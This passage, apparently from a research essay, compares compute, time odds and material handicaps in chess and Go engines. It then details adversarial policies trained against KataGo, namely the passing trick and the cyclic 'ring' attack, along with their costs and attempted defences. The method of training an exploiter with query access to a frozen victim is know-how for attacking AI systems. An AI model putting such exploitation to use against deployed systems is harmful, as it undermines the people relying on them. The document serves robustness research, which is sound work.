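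In chess with equal time, AlphaZero scored 57%, an Elo lead of 52 points, and its opponent needed somewhere between 10 and 30 times as much thinking time to make up for it. Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 in fast games was two to three times as large, but five to seven times the thinking time was enough to offset it. In shogi (Japanese chess), where draws are rare, AlphaZero won 91% of its equal-time games against the champion program Elmo, a lead of about 400 points. With a hundredth of Elmo's time it won 46%, so Elmo needed a little under 100 times as much time to match it. AlphaZero's Elo lead was thus about eight times as large in shogi as in chess, but the time factor that offset it was only three to ten times as large.

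These matches are better evidence about the effect of extra time than about the effect of extra compute. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's neural-network chips, which perform far more operations per second than the cores. Stockfish may well have done less arithmetic than AlphaZero even with 30 times as much time. DeepMind ran each program on the hardware it was designed for, which is reasonable for a contest between programs but leaves the compute ratio unknown.

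DeepMind gave AlphaZero, the stronger program, less time instead of giving Stockfish more. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, so if it had kept its three hours, Stockfish might have needed more than 30 times as long to catch up.

### Very long odds and recent releases

Some informal matches have given the weaker program a much larger hardware advantage. *Komodo 8* (Albert Silver, 2014) reports a match between that engine, running on a smartphone, and Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, running on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws. The match had only six games because Silver entered the moves by hand, and the article's publisher, ChessBase, sells Komodo. Still, the result suggests that, for this pair, eight years of software improvements outweighed a roughly 50-fold hardware advantage.

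In November 2025 a Chess.com user gave Stockfish 1.9.1, from 2011, two hours for a game in which Stockfish 17.1 had one minute. The old version lost despite having 120 times as much time (Omnius8472, 2025, *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*). Omnius8472 concludes that extra time could never make an old engine as strong as today's best, and that it might add 400 points at most. A single game can't support these conclusions, because an engine would also lose fairly often to an equally strong opponent.

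A hobbyist's 2026 match on the TalkChess forum, *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, gave Houdini 6 a hundred times as much time as Stockfish 18. Houdini lost heavily. It also finished last, scoring 13.5%, in a tournament where it had five times as much time as its opponents. The hobbyist blames Houdini's handwritten evaluation for missing positional dangers that neural networks recognise. If so, searching further with the same evaluation might not help much, but the match doesn't show whether 1,000 times as much time would have been enough.

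The Stockfish project has not published time odds for its latest versions. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, won four times as many pairs as it lost against version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September, won more than three times as many as it lost against version 18. These are leads of roughly 60 and 50 points on the pair scale. In the slow games, Stockfish 14 gained about 50 points per doubling of time at the longest odds. If that rate applied here, each new release would improve on the previous one by about as much as doubling the previous one's thinking time would.

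### Does the required ratio keep growing?

The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 suggest that the weaker side's handicap grows when both sides get more compute. On the pair scale, version 17's lead with ordinary openings and equal time rose from 155 points in fast games to 205 in slow ones, while the benefit to version 14 of having eight times as much time fell from 193 points to 157.

In longer games, Elo gaps between versions of a program usually narrow, but the gain from extra time falls faster, so the weaker version would need a larger multiple of its opponent's compute to catch up. In ratings published by Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 14's lead over Stockfish 8 falls from 377 points in 8-second games to 277 in one-minute games, a drop of about a quarter. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, giving Stockfish 9 eight times as much time as a copy of itself was worth 253 points when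 the copy had 15 seconds for 40 moves and 152 when it had two minutes, a drop of 40%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different engines and conditions.

The way the programs search offers a possible explanation. A chess engine looks a certain number of moves ahead, its depth, and the number of positions it must examine grows exponentially:

positions = B^depth

The branching factor, B, is the average factor by which the number of positions searched grows with each extra step of depth. Newer versions of Stockfish discard more unpromising moves, so their B is smaller. To look equally far ahead, an old version with branching factor B₁ must search (B₁/B₂)^depth times as many positions as a new version with branching factor B₂, and this ratio grows with depth. In the wiki's measurements from the starting position, Stockfish 14 needed 3.4 times as many positions as Stockfish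 17 to reach depth 20, 6 times as many at depth 30 and 9 times as many at depth 37.

Engines searching to the same depth can differ in strength, however, because an engine that discards more moves also overlooks more. The tests on rebel13.nl include matches between Stockfish 8 and ProDeo, a much weaker engine, with both limited to the same depth. ProDeo scored 92% at depth 4 but only 30% at depth 12. Stockfish's heavy pruning weakens it a lot in shallow searches and helps only in deep ones, where it saves enough time to look much further ahead. This is the kind of adaptation to faster computers that Christiano had in mind.

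The evidence for a growing ratio is still thin because it comes from one pair of closely related engines at two game lengths. Hippke found a nearly constant ratio for Stockfish 3 and 13 across several short time limits, though these may have been too close together to reveal a trend. A direct test would give Stockfish 17 one minute and Stockfish 14 between 10 and 30 times as much, to find the ratio at which they score evenly, and then repeat the search with four minutes for Stockfish 17. If the ratio were no higher at four minutes than at one, the claim would fail for this pair. Refuting it as a general rule would require the same result with unrelated engines, ideally ones tuned for different speeds.

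The required ratio cannot grow forever in a finite game if the weaker program would eventually play perfectly. Once it has enough compute to do so, it needs no more, however much its opponent has. If the opponent's compute keeps rising after that, the ratio falls and eventually drops below 1. Jones's networks reached perfect play in Hex on small boards.

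## Handicap matches: a better position against a better player

The weaker player can get a head start on the board instead of extra thinking time. In chess, the stronger side removes some of its pieces before the game, which players call giving odds. In Go, the weaker side places extra stones before play begins. These matches show how large a lead must be to offset a gap in skill.

### An amateur against Stockfish

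titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, set out to find the odds at which an ordinary player could beat Stockfish 14. titotal, a blogger who plays casually online, estimates their own rating at about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Masters rate about 2,200 on that scale and the world's best player about 2,850. Stockfish 14 rates about 3,550, which gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. The engine played at full strength with one second per move.

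The last column of the table gives titotal's estimate of the rating a player would need to get the same score against Stockfish without a handicap.

| Stockfish plays without | Games | titotal's result | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | A few | Lost them all | – |
| A rook | About 50 | One win, after a first draw at around game 20 | 2,750 |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins, two losses | 3,550 |
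| A queen | 10 | Lost only one | 3,900 |

titotal's strategy was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. At queen odds titotal therefore began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides had traded off their knights and bishops, the count was 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

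Rook odds were far harder than two-bishop odds, although the usual count puts them only one point apart. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and doing little until late in the game, which leaves the opening almost even. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds-playing bots described below, gives different piece values for the start of a game. If a missing f-pawn counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. Two bishops are then worth 7 points and a rook only 4, which fits titotal's results much better.

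The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal argues that a large enough imbalance of resources always overcomes greater intelligence, and that an extra queen is enough for an amateur to beat Stockfish. titotal adds that in a real conflict, the equivalent of a queen would have to be a population advantage much larger than 30%, because secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side.

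### Three objections

Readers of the experiment objected that Stockfish is a poor choice for the stronger side. Its developers tune it for normal chess, where it never starts a game without its queen. It also assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When a player is a queen down, every move loses against best replies, so the engine has little basis for choosing a tricky move over a harmless one. titotal had noticed something similar and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than an engine at rook odds by setting traps that an amateur would miss.

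The bots that volunteers have since built from Leela Chess Zero support this objection. Leela Chess Zero reports that by late 2025, a human needed to be rated about 2,400, close to the strength of an international master, to break even in fast games against the bot that plays without a queen. titotal, rated 1,100, had won nine games in ten. Fast games favour the machine, which may explain some of the difference. But even if slower games lowered the requirement by 600 points, which is about the effect at rook odds, a player would still need to be rated around 1,800.

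A second objection is that titotal did not play like a typical 1,100-rated player. Instead, titotal traded pieces, a plan made for odds games. One reader who had given titotal a 1% chance at queen odds had not expected such a plan. If adapting to the handicap helped, a side that cannot adapt needs a larger lead than the table suggests. It also took titotal about 50 attempts to win a game at rook odds, and a defender who must survive the first attack cannot practice like that.

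The third suggestion was to let engines play both sides, which would remove the human's ability to adapt and allow thousands of games. The result would depend on how the experimenter weakened one engine. If it searched less deeply, its opponent's search would cover everything its own did and more, whereas an engine that sometimes played random moves would make different kinds of mistakes. *SAI* (2019) reports a small experiment of this kind on a 9×9 Go board. When strong networks gave up 7 of the second player's usual 7.5 points of compensation, their games against one weaker network became even, so the gap in training was worth about 7 points on that board.

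### Bots that train to play from behind

Leela's developers began by training the network on games at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The network could therefore learn which positions people handle badly.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes the resulting style. The bot retreats from exchanges even when this worsens its position, and it steers toward pawn structures that few people have studied. An equally strong engine would punish many of these moves. The bot illustrates the third way to be smarter, knowing the opponent's weaknesses, though it targets human players in general rather than one player.

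A decade ago, the best engine, Komodo, could give an ordinary grandmaster a knight and score about even in blitz (games of a few minutes). Its successor, Komodo Dragon, later played three knight-odds matches against grandmasters in slower games of 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10, which Marcogio9 gives as the best earlier result by an engine. In 2024, the new Leela network played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same handicap and speed, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. Komodo Dragon scored 33% and Leela 83%, a difference of about 400 Elo points if their opponents were equally strong.

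Earlier in 2024, before Leela had this training, the grandmaster David Navara found it manageable at knight odds. Sadler, also a grandmaster, reports that Navara prepared five rules, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions simple. Navara later cut his time from five minutes plus three seconds a move to three minutes plus one second a move, to give Leela better chances.

The next table gives results for the specialised bots. The results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The rook-odds results against other players come from the report on the Jerusalem tournament. In bullet games, each side has only a minute or two.

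| The bot plays without | Speed | Opponents | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drew the match |

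The November 2025 tournament in Jerusalem is the strictest test because the games were slow, the players met in one room and prize money discouraged careless play. The bot moved at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on one graphics card, and still beat several titled players. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 92%. Kaufman estimates from this event that a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to match the bot in slow games at rook odds, and about 2,600 at knight odds.

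In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen for the opponent's knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and the bot's performance fell by more than 100 points, though the players had also gained experience by then. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, achieved a winning score. He lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead 20 to 14, so practice mattered even at his level.

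As in matches with unequal thinking time, avoiding defeat was easier than winning. The Jerusalem players won only 16% of their rook-odds games but won or drew 42%. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge got draws fairly easily because the bot allowed repetitions while it was still far behind.

Casual online games are less reliable evidence. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots human win rates against a bot that gives larger handicaps, and its author thinks the data overstate the bot's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many also play as fast as the bot, although they don't have to.

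### When more search makes the stronger side worse

Training was only part of the improvement. For a while, Leela's developers had to limit the bot's search because searching more than a certain number of positions made it weaker in odds games. As a normal search continues, it gives more weight to the opponent's best reply. A shallow search may choose a trap that a person would fall into, but a deeper search finds the refutation and rejects the trap.

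*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the search treats the opponent's moves. It explores the opponent's replies normally for a small, fixed number of visits, then freezes each reply's share of those visits and picks replies at random in those proportions. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while the program can examine its own moves to any depth. Joshi compared the modified search with the original at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

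| Positions searched per move | Games won, normal search | Games won, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If these percentages are close to the expected scores, the new method gained about 46 Elo points per doubling of search across the whole range. The old method lost about 80 points when its search went from 800 positions to 20,000. The rating curves for normal chess would not have shown this, because the opponent in those games really was another engine looking for the best move. Against people online, the new search added about 150 points.

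These figures also partly address the third objection, because only the stronger side's search changes while the handicap stays the same. They don't show how much extra search the side with the queen would need to hold its lead.

### Two stones in Go

Go handicaps are easier to compare because each extra stone is worth a fairly steady number of points. Before strong programs existed, players said a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect opponent.

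In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave a two-stone handicap to Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, and won in 77 moves. It had won 30 of 34 such games against professionals after an upgrade that month, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. That November the professional Li Qincheng beat it with a two-stone handicap. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, was surprised that he won in a sprawling fight rather than by playing safe. Lee Sedol beat the Korean program HanDol with two stones in December 2019, but then lost a game without a handicap and the deciding third game, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020).

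Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in July 2026 and won the match 2–1. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reports that he also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). The organisers combined the two advantages to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

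The match therefore can't show that two stones alone are enough. Lee has said that he lost to AI with two stones, and barely won when he had unlimited time and it had 20 seconds a move (Kim, in *Can't stop AI in Go*). Leela's history in chess also suggests that a Go program trained against imitations of professionals might be able to give more stones than KataGo can. The number of stones a human needs also depends on what the human knows. One researcher gave a strong Go bot nine stones and still beat it by exploiting a specific flaw.

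### Converting a piece into thinking time

The rook-odds results allow a rough conversion from material to time. The bot performed at 2,909 in blitz and 2,321 in slow games, so the slower speed was worth 588 rating points to its human opponents. In a 60-move game, a player has about 5 minutes in blitz and 120 minutes in a slow game, which is 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings. Each doubling of the human's time was therefore worth about 128 points.

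An even match in slow games requires a rating of 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds. A 2,400-rated player who gets only a knight is thus 200 points short, and

extra time needed = 2^(200/128) ≈ 3

The difference between a rook and a knight is worth about a threefold increase in thinking time. Different people played the fast and slow games, and many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers whose official ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Kaufman says the usual gap between the two speeds is about 500 points, which would raise the estimate to 3.6 times.

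The value of a whole piece depends heavily on the players' skill. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is near international master level, 600 at a rating of 1,800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight seldom decides the game. At 128 points per doubling, 1,000 points would correspond to more than 200 times as much thinking time, but this extrapolates far beyond the 24-fold range of the data.

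In chess, an extra knight is worth more rating points as the players improve, while a doubling of compute adds fewer points as engines get stronger. Among strong players, offsetting a lead on the board can therefore require a larger compute advantage than anyone could supply.

### Why a lead is different from compute

A simple formula for Go shows how the two kinds of advantage work. Suppose a player starts H points ahead, makes n moves and on average loses e points per move relative to the opponent. Then

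lead at the end = H − n × e

Handicap stones increase H once, before the game, while compute lowers e on every move. A player can also reduce n, or keep e low, by steering toward a position in which fewer decisions matter.

Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won by 11.5 in 221 moves, so he lost 7 points of his lead over his roughly 110 moves, or 0.06 per move. He could have lost almost three times as much per move and still won. He won the second game, which was longer, by 4.5 points and lost about 0.1 per move. These averages probably overstate Shin's errors, because a player who is ahead often gives up a point to avoid risk.

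Shin's strategy fitted the formula. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided large fights. He could plan this because he knew the size of his lead from the start. Extra compute helps a player find better moves but does not by itself give the player a lead to protect.

Chess players use the same idea when they trade pieces. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 normal games of chess, yet beat the bot within ten games when it started without its bishops and knights. Once the bot had little more than a rook left, the reader could check all its possible replies before moving, so the bot's greater skill hardly mattered.

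The stronger side can plan for the handicap too, and Leela's developers trained it to avoid the trades that make a lead safe. But the starting position still limits what the stronger side can achieve. With an extra queen, perfect play wins against any opponent, so a skilled enough player with the queen will win however clever the other side is. Xiong had reached that level at queen for knight in blitz, but most grandmasters who tried had not. A lead stops helping once the player has lost it, whereas extra compute still helps in a bad position.

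## Superhuman Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Comparing programs by ratings or time odds assumes that a stronger program is stronger against everyone. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo is an exception. It loses to novices, but it won 72% of its games when it searched 600 positions a move and KataGo searched ten million.

### How the adversary learns

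The attacker has a copy of KataGo that never changes. It can give the network any position and read the output, but it can't see the numbers inside the network. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass.

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method to train an adversary. The adversary starts as a random network and trains by playing against KataGo instead of against itself. It learns only from its own moves in those games, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

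The adversary also searches differently from a program in self-play, which predicts its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it draws a reply at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives to each move. On its own turns it searches in the usual way. This method models KataGo correctly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more accurate version runs a KataGo search for every simulated reply, which multiplies the compute by the number of visits in that search.

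The adversary begins training against an early, weak version of KataGo because a randomly initialized network would lose every game against a superhuman program and learn very little. It moves on to a later version each time it wins more than half its games. Once it reaches the strongest network, KataGo's search increases in steps up to 131,072 visits, and the adversary must win 75% of its games to advance.

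### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules that KataGo used have no such step, so a doomed stone still counts unless the opponent has captured it, and an empty area bordered by both colours belongs to nobody.

The first successful adversary took one corner and scattered a few hopeless stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, surrounded nearly everything and passed. The adversary passed too, and the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. This happened in 247 of the 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 135 points, but it was about to lose by 86.

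This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training took only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. But with 8 visits a move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games, and with 32 the attack no longer worked. The loss is only two passes away, so even a small search finds it.

Many Go players thought the attack exploited a scoring loophole. In the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several argued that KataGo wins these games under any rules people use, and that it had trained under slightly different rules from those used to score the match. A co-author of the attack replied that the rules were the same, and that KataGo's network receives them as input. Those rules do let KataGo leave doomed stones uncaptured, but only inside territory whose surrounding stones could never be captured, even if the opponent made any number of moves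 in a row. KataGo's surrounding stones in these games did not meet that condition.

More search stopped KataGo from passing, which supports the co-author. Search would not have had that effect if KataGo had been playing by different rules. One critic withdrew the objection for this reason. Another accepted the facts but doubted that they matter, since people rarely use KataGo with so little search. That is a fair objection to the passing trick, but the next attack worked even when KataGo used far more search than people normally give it.

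Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule could also force KataGo to lose stones, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that can't pass has to move. They then trained a new adversary against this version of KataGo and exposed a much more serious weakness.

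### The ring

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical win by the adversary. The adversary played badly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group that looked dead, which KataGo surrounded. By move 74 KataGo's surrounding stones formed a closed ring, and the adversary began slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, and a person who had played for a few months might have found one. It played elsewhere, lost the ring and lost the game by 83.5 points.

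KataGo usually remains more than 99% confident that it will win until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. In one game, its estimated chance of winning fell from 91% to below 1%, then changed direction four more times within 24 moves.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set this trap, so it wins or loses by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the same site, shows eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six by 90 to 168 points and lost the other two by 128 and 283.

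David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested an explanation in the comments on a blog post about the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network processes the board in layers, and in each layer a point receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can travel round and be added again, so the group appears to have far more liberties than it does. To count correctly, the network would have to track which points it had already counted. Large rings in any danger probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training rarely rewards learning this.

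Wu was more than 70% confident in the outline of this explanation. In many positions, cutting the ring at one point corrected the network's evaluation even though the tactical situation was otherwise the same. However, Tseng, McLean and colleagues also found the weakness in a program with a different kind of network (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024), so passing information between neighbours can't be the whole cause. They think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

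### How much more search helps

The table shows results for the strongest version of the adversary, which used 600 visits throughout. KataGo played without the block on passing. The last column gives each win rate as an Elo lead.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

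KataGo is already well above the best humans at 4,096 visits (positions searched) per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Ten million is almost 17,000 times as many visits as the adversary used, and far more than KataGo used in any of the adversary's training games.

Extra search helped KataGo, but slowly. From the top row to the bottom, its search increased by a factor of about 2,400, or 11 doublings, and the adversary's lead fell by 459 points. That is about 41 points per doubling, compared with 148 in games between ordinary KataGo networks. If the trend continued, KataGo would need around 160 million visits per move for an even match, and more than a thousand years per move to win 99% of its games.

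This extrapolation is very rough. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At the low end of that range, KataGo would need only about 15 years per move. KataGo also ran 1,024 searches in parallel at that setting, which makes each visit less useful, so the table probably understates what search can do, but search is still not a practical defence.

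Extra compute helped the adversary when it was used to predict KataGo's replies more accurately, but not when it was used to search further with a poor model of KataGo. The adversary played best with between 128 and 600 visits, and going beyond 600 may have made it weaker. Wang and colleagues also found five positions in which it had made a mistake that lost a won game against KataGo with a million visits. They reran its search with the more accurate version, which lets the simulated KataGo search before replying. With 10 visits for each simulated reply, the adversary found the right move in two of the five positions, and with 100,000 it found the right move in all five.

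### Why search corrects the mistake so slowly

To see how much search KataGo needs to avoid the trap, Wang and colleagues tested it on positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. They used ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to save the game, and six more where the capture was only three moves away. The games were played against an earlier adversary that had trained against much less search.

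| KataGo's visits | Solved, out of ten | Solved, three moves from capture, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 moves for the earlier adversary against KataGo with 1,600. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

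A search depends on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Here the network rates almost every position on the way to the capture as won, so the search detects the danger only at or very near the capture. If three moves look reasonable at each turn, there are nine times as many lines to search for a trap two moves deeper.

Even after the search finds the capture, it needs time to change its choice, because it scores each move by the average of all the evaluations below it. Suppose 100,000 visits to a losing move have returned an average win probability of 99%. If every later visit ended in the capture and returned 0%, the search would still need another 10,000 visits to bring the average down to 90%. It might then switch to another move that also fails to prevent the capture, since the network rates nearly all moves as winning, and it would have to refute that move too.

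How much search is needed to offset a flaw therefore depends heavily on how soon the flaw is punished. A search of 32 visits was enough for the passing trick, but some of the rings needed more than a billion.

### What the attack cost

The ring adversary took 2,223 Nvidia V100 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo took at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most 14% as much compute. A version trained with about half the adversary's compute won 94% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits and the block on passing.

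The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo. Its training compute was a much larger fraction of KataGo's, because the attacker has to run KataGo's search in every training game, and the late games used a lot of search. A victim that searches more is therefore harder to beat and also takes more compute to train against. But the attacker only has to train once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game.

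Jones's measurements in Hex, where each doubling of compute added about 150 Elo points, allow a rough estimate of how much compute the attacker saved by training against one opponent. At that rate, an ordinary program would need about 18 times KataGo's training compute to score 97.3% against it with equal search. The adversary needed about a seventh of KataGo's compute, so the saving was a factor of roughly 125. The rate may be different in Go, but the estimated saving is so large that it would still be substantial.

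A copy of AlphaZero had such weaknesses too. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method to measure how exploitable it was. An exact measurement would require the best possible opponent against the program, which nobody can compute for Go, but any opponent's win rate gives a lower bound. The opponent trained for the paper won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

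It is unclear whether that AlphaZero was superhuman, because it never played people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in three ways, and the estimates ranged from around the 300th best player in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol. Their own result is better evidence, because KataGo with ten million visits is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

### People can learn the trick

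Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot, which someone outside the project had built from KataGo. Pelrine then gave the bot three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won every time. A professional with nine extra stones would normally be almost certain to beat any opponent.

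A lead on the board protects a player well against an opponent who gains a fraction of a point per move, as in Shin Jin-seo's games against KataGo, but it helps much less if the player can lose a hundred points in one capture without seeing the danger.

The weakness is common to many Go programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, an independent open-source program, at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used the same attack against Tencent's Fine Art and several other programs. The adversary itself did less well against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It won those games even though both programs are stronger than any human and it was predicting their replies as if they were KataGo.

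### Why ratings did not predict this

The researchers also let the public play the adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, which is a novice's level and below GnuGo, an old program more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than Lee Sedol. KataGo with 512 visits is roughly 600 points above the best human. Based on these ratings, the adversary would have less than one chance in a million of winning a game against KataGo.

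Ratings summarise results against the opponents a player has faced. KataGo's versions mostly play each other. They share the same weakness and rarely form large rings, so their games don't reveal it.

Before these attacks, there was some reason to think such reversals would be rare among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied how often games depart from transitivity, as rock-paper-scissors does. They proved that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies, where each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their construction, each player uses its early moves to spell out an identification number in stones on its own half of the board. Both players then consult a prearranged table to decide who will lose.

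Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common among mediocre strategies and become rarer towards both the worst and the best, giving the shape of a spinning top. They sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several games, using different search depths and random seeds, and found the predicted shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

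The claim must be true at the very top, because a perfect player can't lose from a fair position. But KataGo's defeats show that a program can be far better than any human and still be far from perfect. The evidence for the spinning top was also weak on this question, because the Go test used a 3×3 board, and varying search depth and random seeds was unlikely to produce an opponent tailored to exploit one particular program. Czarnecki and colleagues warned that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people, and mentioned the exploits that human players had found in OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2.

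The adversary's results against older versions of KataGo are another example of a cycle. Without search, an early and much weaker version resisted the finished attack better than the strongest one did. Pelrine's analysis of games from partway through the adversary's training suggests that this is because the early version makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and some of them happen to save the group under attack. The stronger version had learned not to waste moves like this.

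### Which side was smarter?

KataGo was much better at Go than the adversary, had at least seven times as much training compute and, in the longest games, searched thousands of times as many positions. The adversary's advantages were that it could train against an exact, unchanging copy of KataGo and had to beat only that opponent. It was smarter only in the narrow sense that it had learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses.

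*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that programs with such a weakness don't deserve to be called superhuman, because a strong amateur can beat them. It compares using the trick to preparing for a chess opponent with a computer, which nobody thinks makes the win any less the player's own. A critic in the comments replied that the trick came from a large computation with unlimited access to the Go program, and that someone who could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times could not take full credit for beating him.

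Both sides have a point, because "superhuman" can mean stronger than any human in ordinary games or safe against every human. The best programs are still superhuman in the first sense, as the handicap matches showed, but the programs Pelrine faced were not safe against every human. The second meaning is the one that matters for a defender, since an attacker can choose an unusual strategy.

The result suggests that a defender that stays the same while others study it is vulnerable, even if it has far more skill and compute than they do. A weaker defender could also find and exploit a stronger attacker's weaknesses if it had a fixed copy to practise on. In either case, keeping a system secret gives only partial protection. Pelrine learned the trick from games played only against the public version of the program, and used it to beat someone else's private version on KGS.

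## Attempts to make Go programs hard to exploit

The ring attack worked against a fixed copy of KataGo. KataGo's developer soon began training later versions on positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The defences largely stopped the original attack, but each lost to a new one.

### Two measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues measure a program's resistance to attack by its training-compute robustness, which is the least training compute needed to produce an opponent that wins a chosen share of games against it. The opponent must not use more compute per move than the program does. Dividing this minimum by the program's own training compute gives a percentage. A figure of 10% means that an attacker can train such an opponent with a tenth of the compute used to train the program.

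Nobody can measure this minimum exactly, because it covers every possible training method, including ones that nobody has invented. Experiments can only put an upper bound on robustness. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the compute that attack used, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that another method would have worked.

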